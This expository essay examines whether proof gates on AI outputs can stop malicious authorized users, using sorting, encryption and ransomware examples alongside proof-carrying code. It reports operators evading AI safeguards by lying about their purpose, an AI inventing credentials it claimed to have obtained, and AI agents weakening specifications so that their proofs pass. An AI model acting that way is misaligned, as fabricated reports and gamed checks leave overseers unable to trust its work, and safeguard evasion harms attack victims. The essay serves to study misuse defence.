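# Proof-gated AI outputs and deliberate misuse by authorized users

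## What a proof gate checks, and who counts as a malicious authorized user

A proof gate releases an AI system's output only if a checker accepts a proof that the output meets a written specification. It is meant to protect people from an AI system that makes mistakes or that they have no reason to trust. The danger can also come from the person requesting the output, and if that person also writes the specification, it is unclear what the proof protects.

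The gate relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or machine behaves as specified. Such a proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones somebody tested. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed holding advanced AI systems to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argued that testing alone isn't enough to meet those standards. As an example, they noted that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

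### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a requester (the person or organization that asks the AI system for an output) wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, smallest first. A checker can't work with that sentence. Someone has to turn it into a task specification, a formal statement of what the requester wants the output to do. For sorting, two clauses are enough. For every input list *a*, the list *b* that the routine returns must satisfy:

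- *b* is in order: *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*;
- *b* has the same contents as *a*: every value occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*.

The second clause is easy to forget, but without it the gate would release a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list satisfies the first clause.

The AI system now writes a candidate routine and a proof. Suppose the routine inserts each number in turn into its place among those already in order. The proof is by induction. An empty list is in order, and inserting one number at the right place in an ordered list leaves the list in order and adds exactly one occurrence of that number. So the two clauses hold for lists of any length.

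The routine and its proof go to the proof checker, a small trusted program that checks each step of the proof without having to find the proof itself. If every step follows from earlier ones by a rule of the logic, and the last line is the statement that this routine meets the specification, the gate releases the routine. If a step fails, the gate withholds the routine, and the AI system can try again.

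A refusal means only that the gate received no valid proof, and the routine may be correct even if its proof is flawed. A release means only that the routine satisfies the two clauses, which leave a lot out. They don't limit running time, so a routine that tried every possible arrangement until it found the right one would pass, even though twenty different numbers have more than two quintillion arrangements. They don't settle the order of equal items, which matters when the items are customer records rather than bare numbers. They also don't forbid the routine from saving a copy of the list somewhere. A careful requester can add clauses for all of this. But nothing in the specification concerns whose numbers these are or what the requester will do with them, and a clause about that would have to describe the requester rather than the routine.

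### Why the author of the proof needs no trust

Each line of a formal proof comes with the rule that justifies it and the earlier lines it rests on. The checker compares the line with the rule and moves on, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Whoever looks for the proof has no such list to follow. If ten moves look plausible at each of thirty steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences to search, against thirty lines to check. Cleverness cuts the search down, but no method removes it in general: Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether a proof of it exists. (Checking is cheap per line. A proof of a large program can still be enormous.)

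Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proofs are often hard to produce even for relatively simple programs, which has kept formal verification expensive in practice. They hope that machine learning will make finding proofs substantially easier, and that the gains will continue as AI improves. The AI system would find the proof, and a small conventional program would do the easier work of checking it.

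That division of labour also means that the AI system need not be trustworthy. A proof with a false step fails the check, whether the error was accidental or deliberate. The guarantee therefore does not depend on how developers built the AI system or on whether anyone can interpret its inner workings.

People still have to trust the checker, the specification, the formal description of the programming language and the computer that runs the result. They also have to trust that the gate releases exactly the file that was checked. All of these can be inspected in a way that a large neural network can't, and the checker at least can be small enough for experts to read line by line.

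A proof gate needs soundness. A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements, and a checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false one. The gate can work without completeness, the property that every true statement has a proof, because incompleteness makes it withhold some good outputs but doesn't make it release bad ones.

### World model, specification and verifier

Sorting is an easy case because everything that matters happens inside the computer. A car's braking controller is harder. It sends a signal to the brakes, but people care whether the car stops in time, which depends on tyres, road and speed. Proving anything about that requires a mathematical description of the controller's surroundings.

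Dalrymple and colleagues build what they call guaranteed safe AI out of three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier guarantees, with a certificate that others can audit, that the AI system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model allows the specification to cover outcomes, rather than only relations between inputs and outputs.

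The proof holds only relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, the car may still crash even though the proof is valid. The paper calculates how much this can weaken the real-world guarantee. If a specification covers *n* time steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand.

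The verifier's guarantee can be absolute, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation. A proof gate as defined here uses the strictest form, which is a proof about the particular output.

This architecture also differs from the sorting example in a way that bears directly on misuse, because the requester no longer controls the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. Their architecture could support an argument about misuse, but they did not work out the case of a hostile requester. They worry mainly about the AI system, and they mention adversarial users chiefly to explain why testing falls short, since an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

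#### Sound overapproximation

No world model captures everything, but it can still support a safety proof if it errs only by allowing too much. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that can really happen, and perhaps more, so whatever is proved safe in the model is safe in fact. If *R* is the set of things that can really happen, *M* is the set the model allows, and *S* is the set of safe ones, then *R* ⊆ *M* and *M* ⊆ *S* together imply *R* ⊆ *S*.

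In the car example, suppose the car actually stops within 12 to 18 metres from a given speed, depending on the road, and the model allows any distance up to 25 metres. If a barrier is 30 metres away, we can prove in this model that the car stops short of it, and the proof holds on the real road. If the barrier is 20 metres away, the proof fails, even though the real car would stop in time. The more the model overapproximates, the more harmless outputs the gate withholds. A model that allowed any stopping distance would be sound but useless, because nobody could prove the car safe in it.

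Human beings are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for them. The world model would contain a set of possible behaviours rather than a single prediction, and the verifier would have to establish safety for each behaviour. This accounts for uncertainty about what people will do, but the set could be so wide that very little passes verification.

It is disputed whether useful models of this kind are possible outside controlled settings. In the LessWrong discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter called the claim that "non-vacuous" sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". Another broadly agreed that most of the programme was in its infancy or did not work yet, but thought enough of it was salvageable, especially software security. The objection does not apply to a sorting routine, because the semantics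 of a programming language provides a complete enough model for the proof. It becomes stronger as the specification covers more of biology or human conduct.

### Four threats, by who is at fault

Discussions of AI safety often run together dangers that have different culprits, and a proof gate does something different about each.

An honest error involves no intent to harm. For example, an AI system might write a sorting routine that drops one copy of every duplicate, which the requester would never have noticed. There is no valid proof that this routine preserves the contents of the list, so a sound gate withholds it. Catching such errors has always been the job of formal verification. But if the specification itself contains a mistake, the gate will enforce that mistake too.

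A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It might deliver a routine that sorts every list correctly except one, which triggers a hidden instruction. Testers would almost certainly never try that list, but the proof has to cover all lists, so the routine fails the gate. This is the strongest reason for wanting a gate around a powerful system that nobody understands. However, the gate checks only what the specification requires. If the specification doesn't forbid copying the list to a file, a routine that does so can pass.

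An intruder gets in without legitimate access. Some intruders tamper, for instance by swapping the routine for another after the check. A gate prevents this swap if it releases only the exact file the checker examined. Other intruders steal a customer's credentials and send their own requests, which the gate processes exactly as it would the customer's. Keeping these intruders out requires access control, since a proof about the output does not help.

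A malicious authorized user is a requester with legitimate access who intends harm. When the risk is honest error or a misaligned AI, the gate protects the requester, who wants the specification met and suffers if it isn't. A malicious requester also wants the specification met, so a gate that checks only their own task specification will stop only outputs that don't work as they asked. Stopping other outputs requires an imposed specification, a formal restriction that is set by someone other than the requester and that every output must also meet.

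### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of this kind of malicious user. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities.

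Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting who they were and what the work was for.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to validate its results, and Anthropic regards this unreliability as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A gate that released only outputs proven to meet the requester's specification would have reduced that obstacle by making Claude more dependable for the attackers, at least for the parts of the job that can be specified formally, such as program code.

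The account comes from Anthropic itself and covers only what the company could observe on its own service. It names no victims, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. It also doesn't say how the group obtained its user accounts, so "authorized" here means only that Anthropic's systems served these people as customers. Nothing in the account suggests that they broke into Anthropic or used someone else's login to reach Claude.

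### Account holders and key thieves in 2026

Later reports show that GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of actors they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose the accounts for the amount of detail available, so the figures don't measure how common misuse is.

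In their breakdown, 574 of the 832 people (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malicious software, while only 54 used it to move through a network they had already entered. So the most common request was for a program, which is the kind of output that formal specifications suit best. Proof gates and real misuse therefore often concern the same kind of output.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) brings the record up to August 2026 and shows that authorized users and intruders can be hard to separate. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to the model. That makes the activist an intruder in the terms used here. A Russian-speaking criminal group started on its own keys and switched to its victims' keys as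 soon as it had stolen them, so its members went from authorized users to intruders mid-operation. Another account, used to draft a grant application for research on smallpox-related viruses, turned out to be a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Models other than Claude are misused too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, covers the misuse of Google's Gemini and other companies' tools.

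The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had its own investigators act as malicious users. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), made public on 18 November, they covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests. The investigators met some resistance on all four platforms, from refusals to account suspensions, but still obtained usable information for an attack from each in under 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

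These tests show that a determined account holder can get harmful help, but not how much that help adds. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The tests are also limited as evidence about proof gates, since a gate built for programs or designs would not have covered a plan in ordinary prose, which has no formal specification to meet.

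In all these cases somebody knew or assumed that the user meant harm, but often nobody can know. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a pipeline for optimizing them. The stated goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the same work could yield incapacitating agents. Such work is called dual use because its outputs can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, which does not show what the researcher intended. It concluded that in such highly technical fields no one can reliably identify a user's intent from the requests. It therefore offers the strongest biological capabilities only through trusted-user programs, which vet the person and the institution. Vetting can reduce the number of malicious people with access, but anyone who passes it with bad intentions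 is still an authorized user and may submit exactly the same specification as an honest colleague.

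## Why a harmful design can pass the gate

A gate that checks only the requester's own specification can't distinguish an honest employee from a dishonest one. This is easiest to see in a system that consists of little besides the gate.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* that AI systems be required to prove that the actions they recommend are safe. In a later online discussion, Omohundro described the purest version of this idea, a powerful AI system that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with formal proofs. He was responding to the worry that AI agents, which have their own goals and act freely in the world, will outcompete tools. He argued that such a system could solve any problem people want solved as well as an agent could.

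The solver receives a problem and returns an answer without the requester stating a reason for asking. Omohundro added that a specification for controlling a physical system would include safety criteria. Without such criteria, the solver returns whatever the requester specified.

### The argument in four premises

1. A proof certifies only that the output meets the specification within the model.
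2. The requester writes the specification.
3. Some harmful aims fit into a specification.
4. The AI system can meet those specifications, and will do so on request.

It follows that a malicious requester can obtain a harmful design that comes with a valid proof.

The gate releases an output when the checker accepts a proof, in the world model, that the output meets the specification. If a malicious requester submits a harmful property as the specification, the checker's soundness helps them, because the gate releases only outputs that have that property.

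The conclusion is only that a harmful design can pass the gate. It leaves open how often this would happen and whether the requester could have got the same design elsewhere. It also depends on all four premises. A designer who wants to prevent misuse can try to make any of the last three false, but the first is true by the definition of a proof.

### Files that nobody can read without the key

Suppose a requester wants a program that locks files so that nobody can read them without the key. The task specification has two clauses:

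- restoration: for every file *f* and key *k*, unlocking with *k* what the program locked with *k* gives back *f* exactly;
- secrecy: nobody who lacks *k* can learn anything about *f* from the locked version, beyond its length, with any feasible amount of computing.

Cryptographers usually prove the second clause by assuming something, for instance that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice, so this proof also holds only within a model.

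An accountancy firm wants both the secrecy and restoration clauses for its backups, so that a thief who takes the backup disk learns nothing about the clients and the firm can recover everything after a fire. A ransomware gang wants the same two clauses. Secrecy stops victims from recovering their files without the gang, and restoration lets the gang offer working files in return for the ransom. Victims have little reason to pay if their files will come back as garbage.

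If we add a third clause requiring that no readable copy of the files remain, the specification describes ordinary disk encryption and still meets the gang's needs. Extortion software differs from a backup tool, which leaves the original files in place, but a firm that encrypts its laptops in case of theft also wants no readable copy left behind.

The two uses differ in who owns the files and who holds the key, and neither fact is in the program. The specification covers all files and all keys. Two files with identical contents can belong to different people, so inspecting the contents can't show who owns them. The program could check whether the account running it has permission to change the files, but an intruder with an administrator's stolen password has that permission. People decide who keeps the key, and the same program works whatever they decide. A requester could add a clause to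 the specification that requires the owner's consent in some checkable form, but a gang has no reason to do so.

The example shows which requests the gate treats alike, but very little about how much a gate would add to crime. Encryption software has been freely available for decades, so no gang needs a solver to get it. Locking files is also only one part of an extortion attack, because the gang first has to get into the victim's network.

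### What the proof covers

People who work on formal verification agree on Premise 1. *AlphaVerus* (2024), which describes a method for generating verified programs, defines a verifier as a function of three inputs: the specification, the code and the proof. The function does not take the requester's identity or purpose as input, so two people who submit the same three inputs always get the same result.

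*AlphaVerus* calls a specification "misaligned" if it fails to capture the desired behaviour. An extortionist's carefully written specification is not misaligned by that definition, because the desired behaviour is whatever the requester wants.

For a physical device, the guarantee also depends on the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Partly for this reason, the textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) insists that the word "verified" must never create a false sense of security. It warns especially about manufacturers who advertise critical systems as verified.

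Even without a physical device, a proof can certify something other than what people wanted. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested AI models on writing programs together with proofs, starting from formal specifications. It reports a manual inspection of five randomly chosen successes for each programming language and data source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original problem. Where a specification was weak, the models correctly gave a trivial solution. *Correctness Firewalls for Synthesized Database Components* (2026) cites a worse result from an experiment in which AI agents had to prove their own work. Over half of the "verified" code was wrong.

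None of these works is about misuse, but the weakness they describe also affects malicious requesters. An extortionist who forgets the restoration clause might receive a program that overwrites every file with zeros. This program satisfies the secrecy clause, since nobody can learn anything from the zeros, but it leaves the extortionist with nothing to sell. Premise 1 gives a malicious requester no advantage over an honest one, because both get what they specified and need the skill to specify what they want.

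### Who writes the specification

Engineers who let AI systems write verified programs already protect the specification from tampering, but the tampering they guard against is the AI's. *ATLAS* (2025), an automated pipeline for producing verified code in bulk, freezes each problem statement after defining it, because the model could otherwise weaken the specification or make the test cases trivial.

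*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) rates the same danger as high-severity. An agent struggling with a proof might subtly weaken a precondition, a condition the program may assume about its input. The paper proposes making specification files read-only while the AI works, running automatic checks for trivially true specifications, and then having a person review the result.

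These locks serve whoever wrote the specification. If that person is malicious, a read-only file prevents the AI system from quietly weakening the harmful aim. The human review could help if the reviewer is not the requester. But to a reviewer, the two clauses about files and keys would look like a description of an ordinary encryption tool.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, creating the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. They want to keep the second step in human hands, with AI helping to make sure that no desirable property is missing. The protection this offers depends heavily on who those humans are. They write that a person or organization that wants to be sure its AI system never invents bioweapons must impose that requirement itself and never run a version that doesn't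 provably obey it. This protects people from their own AI systems, but someone who wants a bioweapon won't impose the requirement.

They nevertheless claim that their scheme can "eliminate misuse", because no malicious user can coax an AI system into doing something it provably cannot do. That claim relies on safety standards agreed on by society rather than the requester. It is compatible with the four-premise argument because premise 2, which is true for the bare solver, is false for the system they describe.

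### Which harmful aims fit into a specification

Premise 3 is strongest for software. A programming language has an exact semantics, so a specification can describe anything a program does inside the computer, harmful or harmless. Tegmark and Omohundro remark that it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. It is then just as easy to specify the opposite, that some input gives access without valid credentials. A defender would ask the solver to prove the first statement, and an attacker would ask it to find such an input.

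This request looks more suspicious than the request for an encryption program, but honest people make it too. Companies pay security testers to find such inputs before criminals do. Again, the honest and malicious requests differ in who owns the computer and whether the owner agreed, and the specification need not mention either.

The argument is much weaker in biology. Proving either that a substance harms people or that it is safe requires a mathematical model of the human body, and researchers dispute whether anyone can build a good enough one. Let *M* again be the set of things the model allows, *S* the set of safe outcomes and *H* the set of harmful ones. A safety proof has to show that *M* ⊆ *S*, and a proof of guaranteed harm has to show that *M* ⊆ *H*. If the model is so coarse that *M* contains both safe and harmful outcomes, neither proof exists. Critics who think biology is too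 complicated for safety proofs should therefore not expect proofs of harm either.

This symmetry offers limited protection because it concerns only guarantees. The missing models prevent anyone from obtaining a design that is proven to be harmful, but a malicious requester can still obtain one that might be. The requester can specify a property that a computer can calculate in a simplified model, hoping that it correlates with harm. The gate would check that the design has this property and release it, and the requester would then have to find out by experiment whether the design is harmful. Honest drug developers work in a similar way, starting their testing from a calculated property.

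Many other harmful aims can hardly be specified formally. For example, a fraudulent letter works if its reader believes it, and nobody has a formal model of that reader. But Premise 3 requires only that *some* harmful aims can be specified, and those involving software are enough to make it true.

### Whether the AI system can and will comply

The first half of premise 4 concerns capability. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that comes close to Omohundro's solver in a narrow field. It takes a formal specification and returns code and a proof checked by the kernel, the small trusted core of the Rocq proof assistant. Its developers tested it on distributed key-value stores, which are databases spread over several machines. They say that experts need person-years to write such proofs by hand, and that their system reduces the effort to hours of computing.

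They also state that its success in other areas, including operating system kernels and cryptographic protocols, is still conjecture. The system doesn't turn ordinary language into formal specifications, so requesters have to supply their own. That excludes most criminals for now, unless they find a second AI system to write the specification, in which case they risk getting one that doesn't mean what they intended.

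The second half of premise 4 is about willingness. Omohundro's solver has no step at which it could refuse. Commercial AI models do refuse some requests because their developers train them to, so premise 4 may be false for a particular model and request. But a trained refusal is a separate safeguard that would work the same way without the gate. It depends on how the model interprets the request, and no proof guarantees it.

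UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats safeguards of this sort separately. It has published an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, for an AI assistant that people might misuse. In the example, a developer hires testers to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort malicious users would need to evade them. When GAO's investigators covertly tested four platforms, evading the safeguards took less than 12 hours on each, and adding a proof gate would not have made it take longer.

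A formal interface might even make refusal harder. People who ask for help in ordinary language often reveal a purpose or have to invent one, and the model can react to either. The two clauses about files and keys state no purpose, so the model could not refuse the gang without also refusing the accountancy firm. The developer could ask requesters for their purpose or review the account's other activity. Both checks might work quite well, but they would have to be added to the gate.

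Refusal is also in some tension with the reason for wanting a solver. Omohundro's proposal is attractive because the AI system needs no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond answering. To refuse a well-formed problem because its sender seems suspicious, a system needs some model of that person and of what might happen next. A separate component could handle this, but the proof wouldn't cover that component, so people would have to trust it.

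### Whether a correctness proof helps an attacker

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion might not matter much. Malicious users already get unverified programs from AI systems, so if a proof adds nothing to the value of a harmful program, a gate does not change the amount of misuse. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* takes this position in a sentence on ethics, which says that its verified outputs introduce no dual-use risks beyond those of unverified AI-written code. This is plausible if it means that the kinds of risk are the same, but harder to accept if it means that the risks are no larger, because the paper also recommends its system for ruling out silent bugs, which have sometimes saved the victims of criminals' software.

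The best-known rescue effort is No More Ransom, which Europol, the Dutch police and two security companies launched in 2016 to help people recover locked files without paying. It began with four decryption tools. By its sixth anniversary in July 2022 it had 136, covering 165 variants of ransomware (software that locks files for ransom), according to eu-LISA's *No More Ransom turns six* (2022). More than 1.5 million people had used them to unlock their devices. Europol's *Hit by ransomware?* (2022) reports the same number of tools and over 10 million downloads.

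Only some of these recoveries show that bugs matter. In February 2024, for example, researchers at South Korea's Kookmin University and the Korea Internet & Security Agency published a way to recover files locked by the Rhysida gang, whose software had a flaw in how it generated keys. A correctness proof would have ruled that flaw out, provided the specification covered key generation. Other recoveries rely on the criminals' actual keys, for instance after the police seize a server. A proof would not have prevented those, because anyone with the key can decrypt the files even if the encryption is perfect. No More Ransom credits its partners with contributing both tools and keys, and the totals combine the two.

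Some apparent victories over ransomware may have been secret ransom payments. Arghire (2026), in *Fake Decryption Tools Masked $11M Markup in Ransomware Recovery Scheme*, reports criminal charges against the head of MonsterCloud, a recovery firm. He allegedly paid ransomware groups for their keys and then charged the victims substantially more for "remediation". If the charges are true, the ransomware worked as designed and the clients paid the ransom without knowing it.

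Some ransomware gangs care about the quality of their encryption. IT-Online's *Ransomware trends and tactics* (2026), which summarizes a report by the security company Kaspersky, notes that some ransomware families have adopted post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Gangs that take this precaution would presumably also welcome a proof that their current software has no security flaws.

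The same report, however, describes a rise in extortion without encryption, in which attackers steal data and threaten to publish it. ITmedia's *「Active Directory乗っ取り」も ランサムウェアが“暗号化だけ”から変化している理由* (2026) gives Kaspersky's explanation. Companies with good backups can restore locked files, but a backup doesn't help against publication, which can damage a company's reputation and lead to large fines. Theft is also harder to detect than encryption, which causes a burst of disk activity. The group KillSec used this method, and Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* attributes almost 1,000 attacks worldwide to the group. Attackers who use this method don't encrypt anything, so a proof that encryption works correctly is of no use to them.

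The extent of the shift is uncertain. Kaspersky sells protection against these attacks, and the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI doesn't see the same pattern. Infosecurity Magazine's *France's Cybersecurity Agency Reports Ransomware Attack Drop in 2025* reports that extortion without encryption has been limited in the agency's data, which includes 128 ransomware attacks for that year. ANSSI also investigated 460 possible data leaks and could link only 42% to actual compromises. The rest were false claims or recycled data from earlier breaches. Evidently some criminals try to profit from attacks that never happened, which doesn't require reliable software either.

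The standard case outside software is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, studied the cult's weapons programmes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and interviewed former members. The sarin attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The biological programme failed because the cult made mistakes in both production and dissemination. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asked why it failed despite the cult's impressive resources and dedicated personnel.

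Aum's incompetence limited the harm it did, so anything that makes malicious people more competent is a cause for concern. But a proof probably would not have made the difference. At the launch of the report on Aum, Danzig stressed the need for hands-on laboratory experience, which a proof about a design doesn't provide. The proof would also rest on a model in which staff carry out each step correctly, and Aum's staff did not. Proofs would have been more useful to the operators in the espionage case Anthropic reported, who had to check Claude's claims themselves.

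### One success against every failure

The strongest reason to think that proofs favour defenders is that attackers can try again. Danzig found it striking that the Aum cult "kept coming back to this" despite its errors. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, also concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum, and that the lack of consequences for its earlier actions emboldened it. He warns that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones.

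Retrying reduces the value of a proof to an attacker. Suppose that each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a proof would make success certain. Without the proof, an attacker who makes *n* attempts fails every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is also the most that the proof can add to the chance of at least one success. If *p* is one in ten, the proof adds 90 percentage points for an attacker with one attempt, about 35 with ten attempts, and about 4 with thirty.

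A defender can't make up for failures in this way. Suppose a system has a hundred parts, each with a 99% chance of having no exploitable flaw. If those chances are independent, the whole system has only about a 37% chance of having none. Further testing can raise each part's chance, but the attacker has to find only one flaw that the testers missed.

An attacker also needs proof less than a defender does. The attacker needs only one input that opens the system, which they can usually find by trial and error, without any theorem proving. The defender has to know that no input opens it, and testing can't establish that when there are too many inputs to try. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes the related point that a proof of functional correctness, meaning that a program does what its specification requires, can block attacks nobody has thought to list. A defender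 can hardly get this assurance any other way.

The asymmetry is weaker for attackers who get few attempts. Each attempt costs money and risks discovery. CNAS describes the police pursuit of Aum as remarkably lax, yet occasional police action still led the cult to shelve its weapons programmes several times. A state that plans to disable an enemy's power grid at the start of a war may get only one chance, because the defenders will repair the weakness as soon as they see it used. That attacker is in the 90-point case, at least for the part of the plan that a proof can cover.

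Ransomware partly reverses the roles of attacker and defender. Once a gang has locked a victim's files, it has a secret to defend, and the victim, the police and security researchers are all looking for a way in. They need only one flaw, so the gang has to rule out every flaw. A single mistake can free many victims at once if the gang used the same program on all of them. A proof is therefore about as useful to the gang as it would be to a bank. But the gang can manage without one by fixing the program after researchers release a decryption tool, or by giving up encryption and threatening to publish the stolen data.

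## Adding a specification the requester cannot change

The most direct reply to the four-premise argument is to add an imposed specification, which makes premise 2 false. The gate then requires a proof for each specification, and the requester controls only the task specification. If *T* is the set of outputs that meet the task specification and *I* is the set that meet the imposed one, every released output lies in *T* ∩ *I*. Whatever *T* the requester chooses, they can't get an output from outside *I*.

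In the file-locking example, the gate's operator might require any program that removes the last readable copy of a file to first save the key in a recovery store on the same computer. A ransomware gang could add a clause to its task specification that forbids saving the key, but then no program could satisfy both specifications, so no proof would exist. Without that clause, the gang would get a program that leaves its victims a way to recover their files.

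The rule also hurts the accountancy firm, which doesn't want the key on a stolen laptop. Once the gang has the program, it may also delete the line that saves the key.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of checking a program against a policy that its supplier can't change is thirty years old. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted to protect the kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Some applications run faster if the kernel runs a piece of their code itself, but an error or a trick in that code could corrupt the whole machine. Their solution was proof-carrying code, a program that comes with a formal proof that it obeys a safety policy. It works in four steps:

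1. The designer of the operating system writes the safety policy and publishes it.
2. The supplier writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works out, from the program it has received, the exact statement that needs proving, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program as often as necessary without checking it again.

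Step 3 protects against a malicious supplier. They can't attach a proof of an easier statement, because the kernel derives the statement itself. If they alter the program after proving it safe, the statement will usually change and the old proof will no longer prove it. If they alter both the program and the proof so that the check succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A user's program may read its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero, and it may not touch anyone else's entry. If *r* is the address of the program's own entry, the policy grants these permissions:

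- the program may read *r* and *r* + 8;
- if the value at *r* is not 0, the program may write to *r* + 8.

The supplier has to prove that these permissions allow every memory access in the program. A seven-line program that adds one to the data word passes because it tests the tag before it writes. Checking its proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

Necula and Lee also wrote four packet filters, small programs that pick out the network traffic an application should receive. Checking each filter took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than under the standard method, in which the kernel interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. The proof checker was about five pages of code.

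A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* compared the method with digital signatures, which let a computer accept only programs signed by a trusted person. Necula considered signatures weak because even trusted people make errors and occasionally act maliciously. This concern includes malicious authorized users, although the ones he had in mind supplied programs rather than requesting them. A proof solves that problem because the party running the program needs to trust only the checker and its own policy.

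### When the recipient is the attacker

In proof-carrying code, the party that runs the program also sets the policy and suffers if the program misbehaves. The arrangement is much weaker when the requester is malicious, because the requester runs the program the AI system supplies, but a third party suffers the harm.

The owner of a kernel wants the check to happen, but a malicious requester would skip it. The operator therefore has to check the output before it leaves the operator's computers. The alternative is compliant hardware, which will not run anything unproved.

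The proof also rests on assumptions about how the program will run. In the table example, the supplier may assume that *r* is the address of the program's own entry because the kernel guarantees it, but nobody guarantees how a malicious requester will run a program. Suppose an AI system proves that a program deletes only files belonging to the person who runs it, assuming that the computer's ownership records are correct. An attacker can change the records before running the program. An imposed specification against misuse therefore has to hold however the requester uses the output, or rest only on assumptions that someone other than the requester enforces.

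A gang could also delete the line that saves the key. Under proof-carrying code, the altered program would need a new proof before the kernel would run it, but the gang can run it on its own computers without one. The restriction works only if turning a permitted output into a harmful one takes real effort. Editing a finished program requires some skill, which would stop some criminals, though they might get help from another AI system.

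Finally, a policy written to protect the recipient may not protect anyone else. The policy for packet filters limits which memory a filter may read and write, and requires the filter to stop eventually. It doesn't restrict which packets the filter selects, so a filter that picked out another person's private messages would pass. Necula and Lee had no reason to forbid this, since they were protecting the kernel. A policy against misuse would have to describe harm to people who may be nowhere near the computer, and it is doubtful that anyone can specify such harm formally.

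### Who sets the restriction

Dalrymple and colleagues would have society set the restriction. Besides the verifier's guarantee, their formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system (Definition 3.1) has two requirements that matter for misuse. The specification must encode societal risk criteria, which should "ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification.

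Because the definition includes the word "ideally," a company or government could write the criteria without consulting anyone and still claim to meet it. If that company or government is malicious, the imposed specification gives no protection against it.

A gate also can't apply societal risk criteria directly, because they typically limit how often accidents of a given size may happen each year, and the gate has to accept or reject outputs one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society accepts one catastrophe per thousand years from a system that releases a million outputs a year. The yearly risk is at most the sum of the risks of the individual outputs, so it is enough to prove that each output has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A low average risk per output wouldn't be enough, because malicious requesters would ask for the most dangerous outputs.

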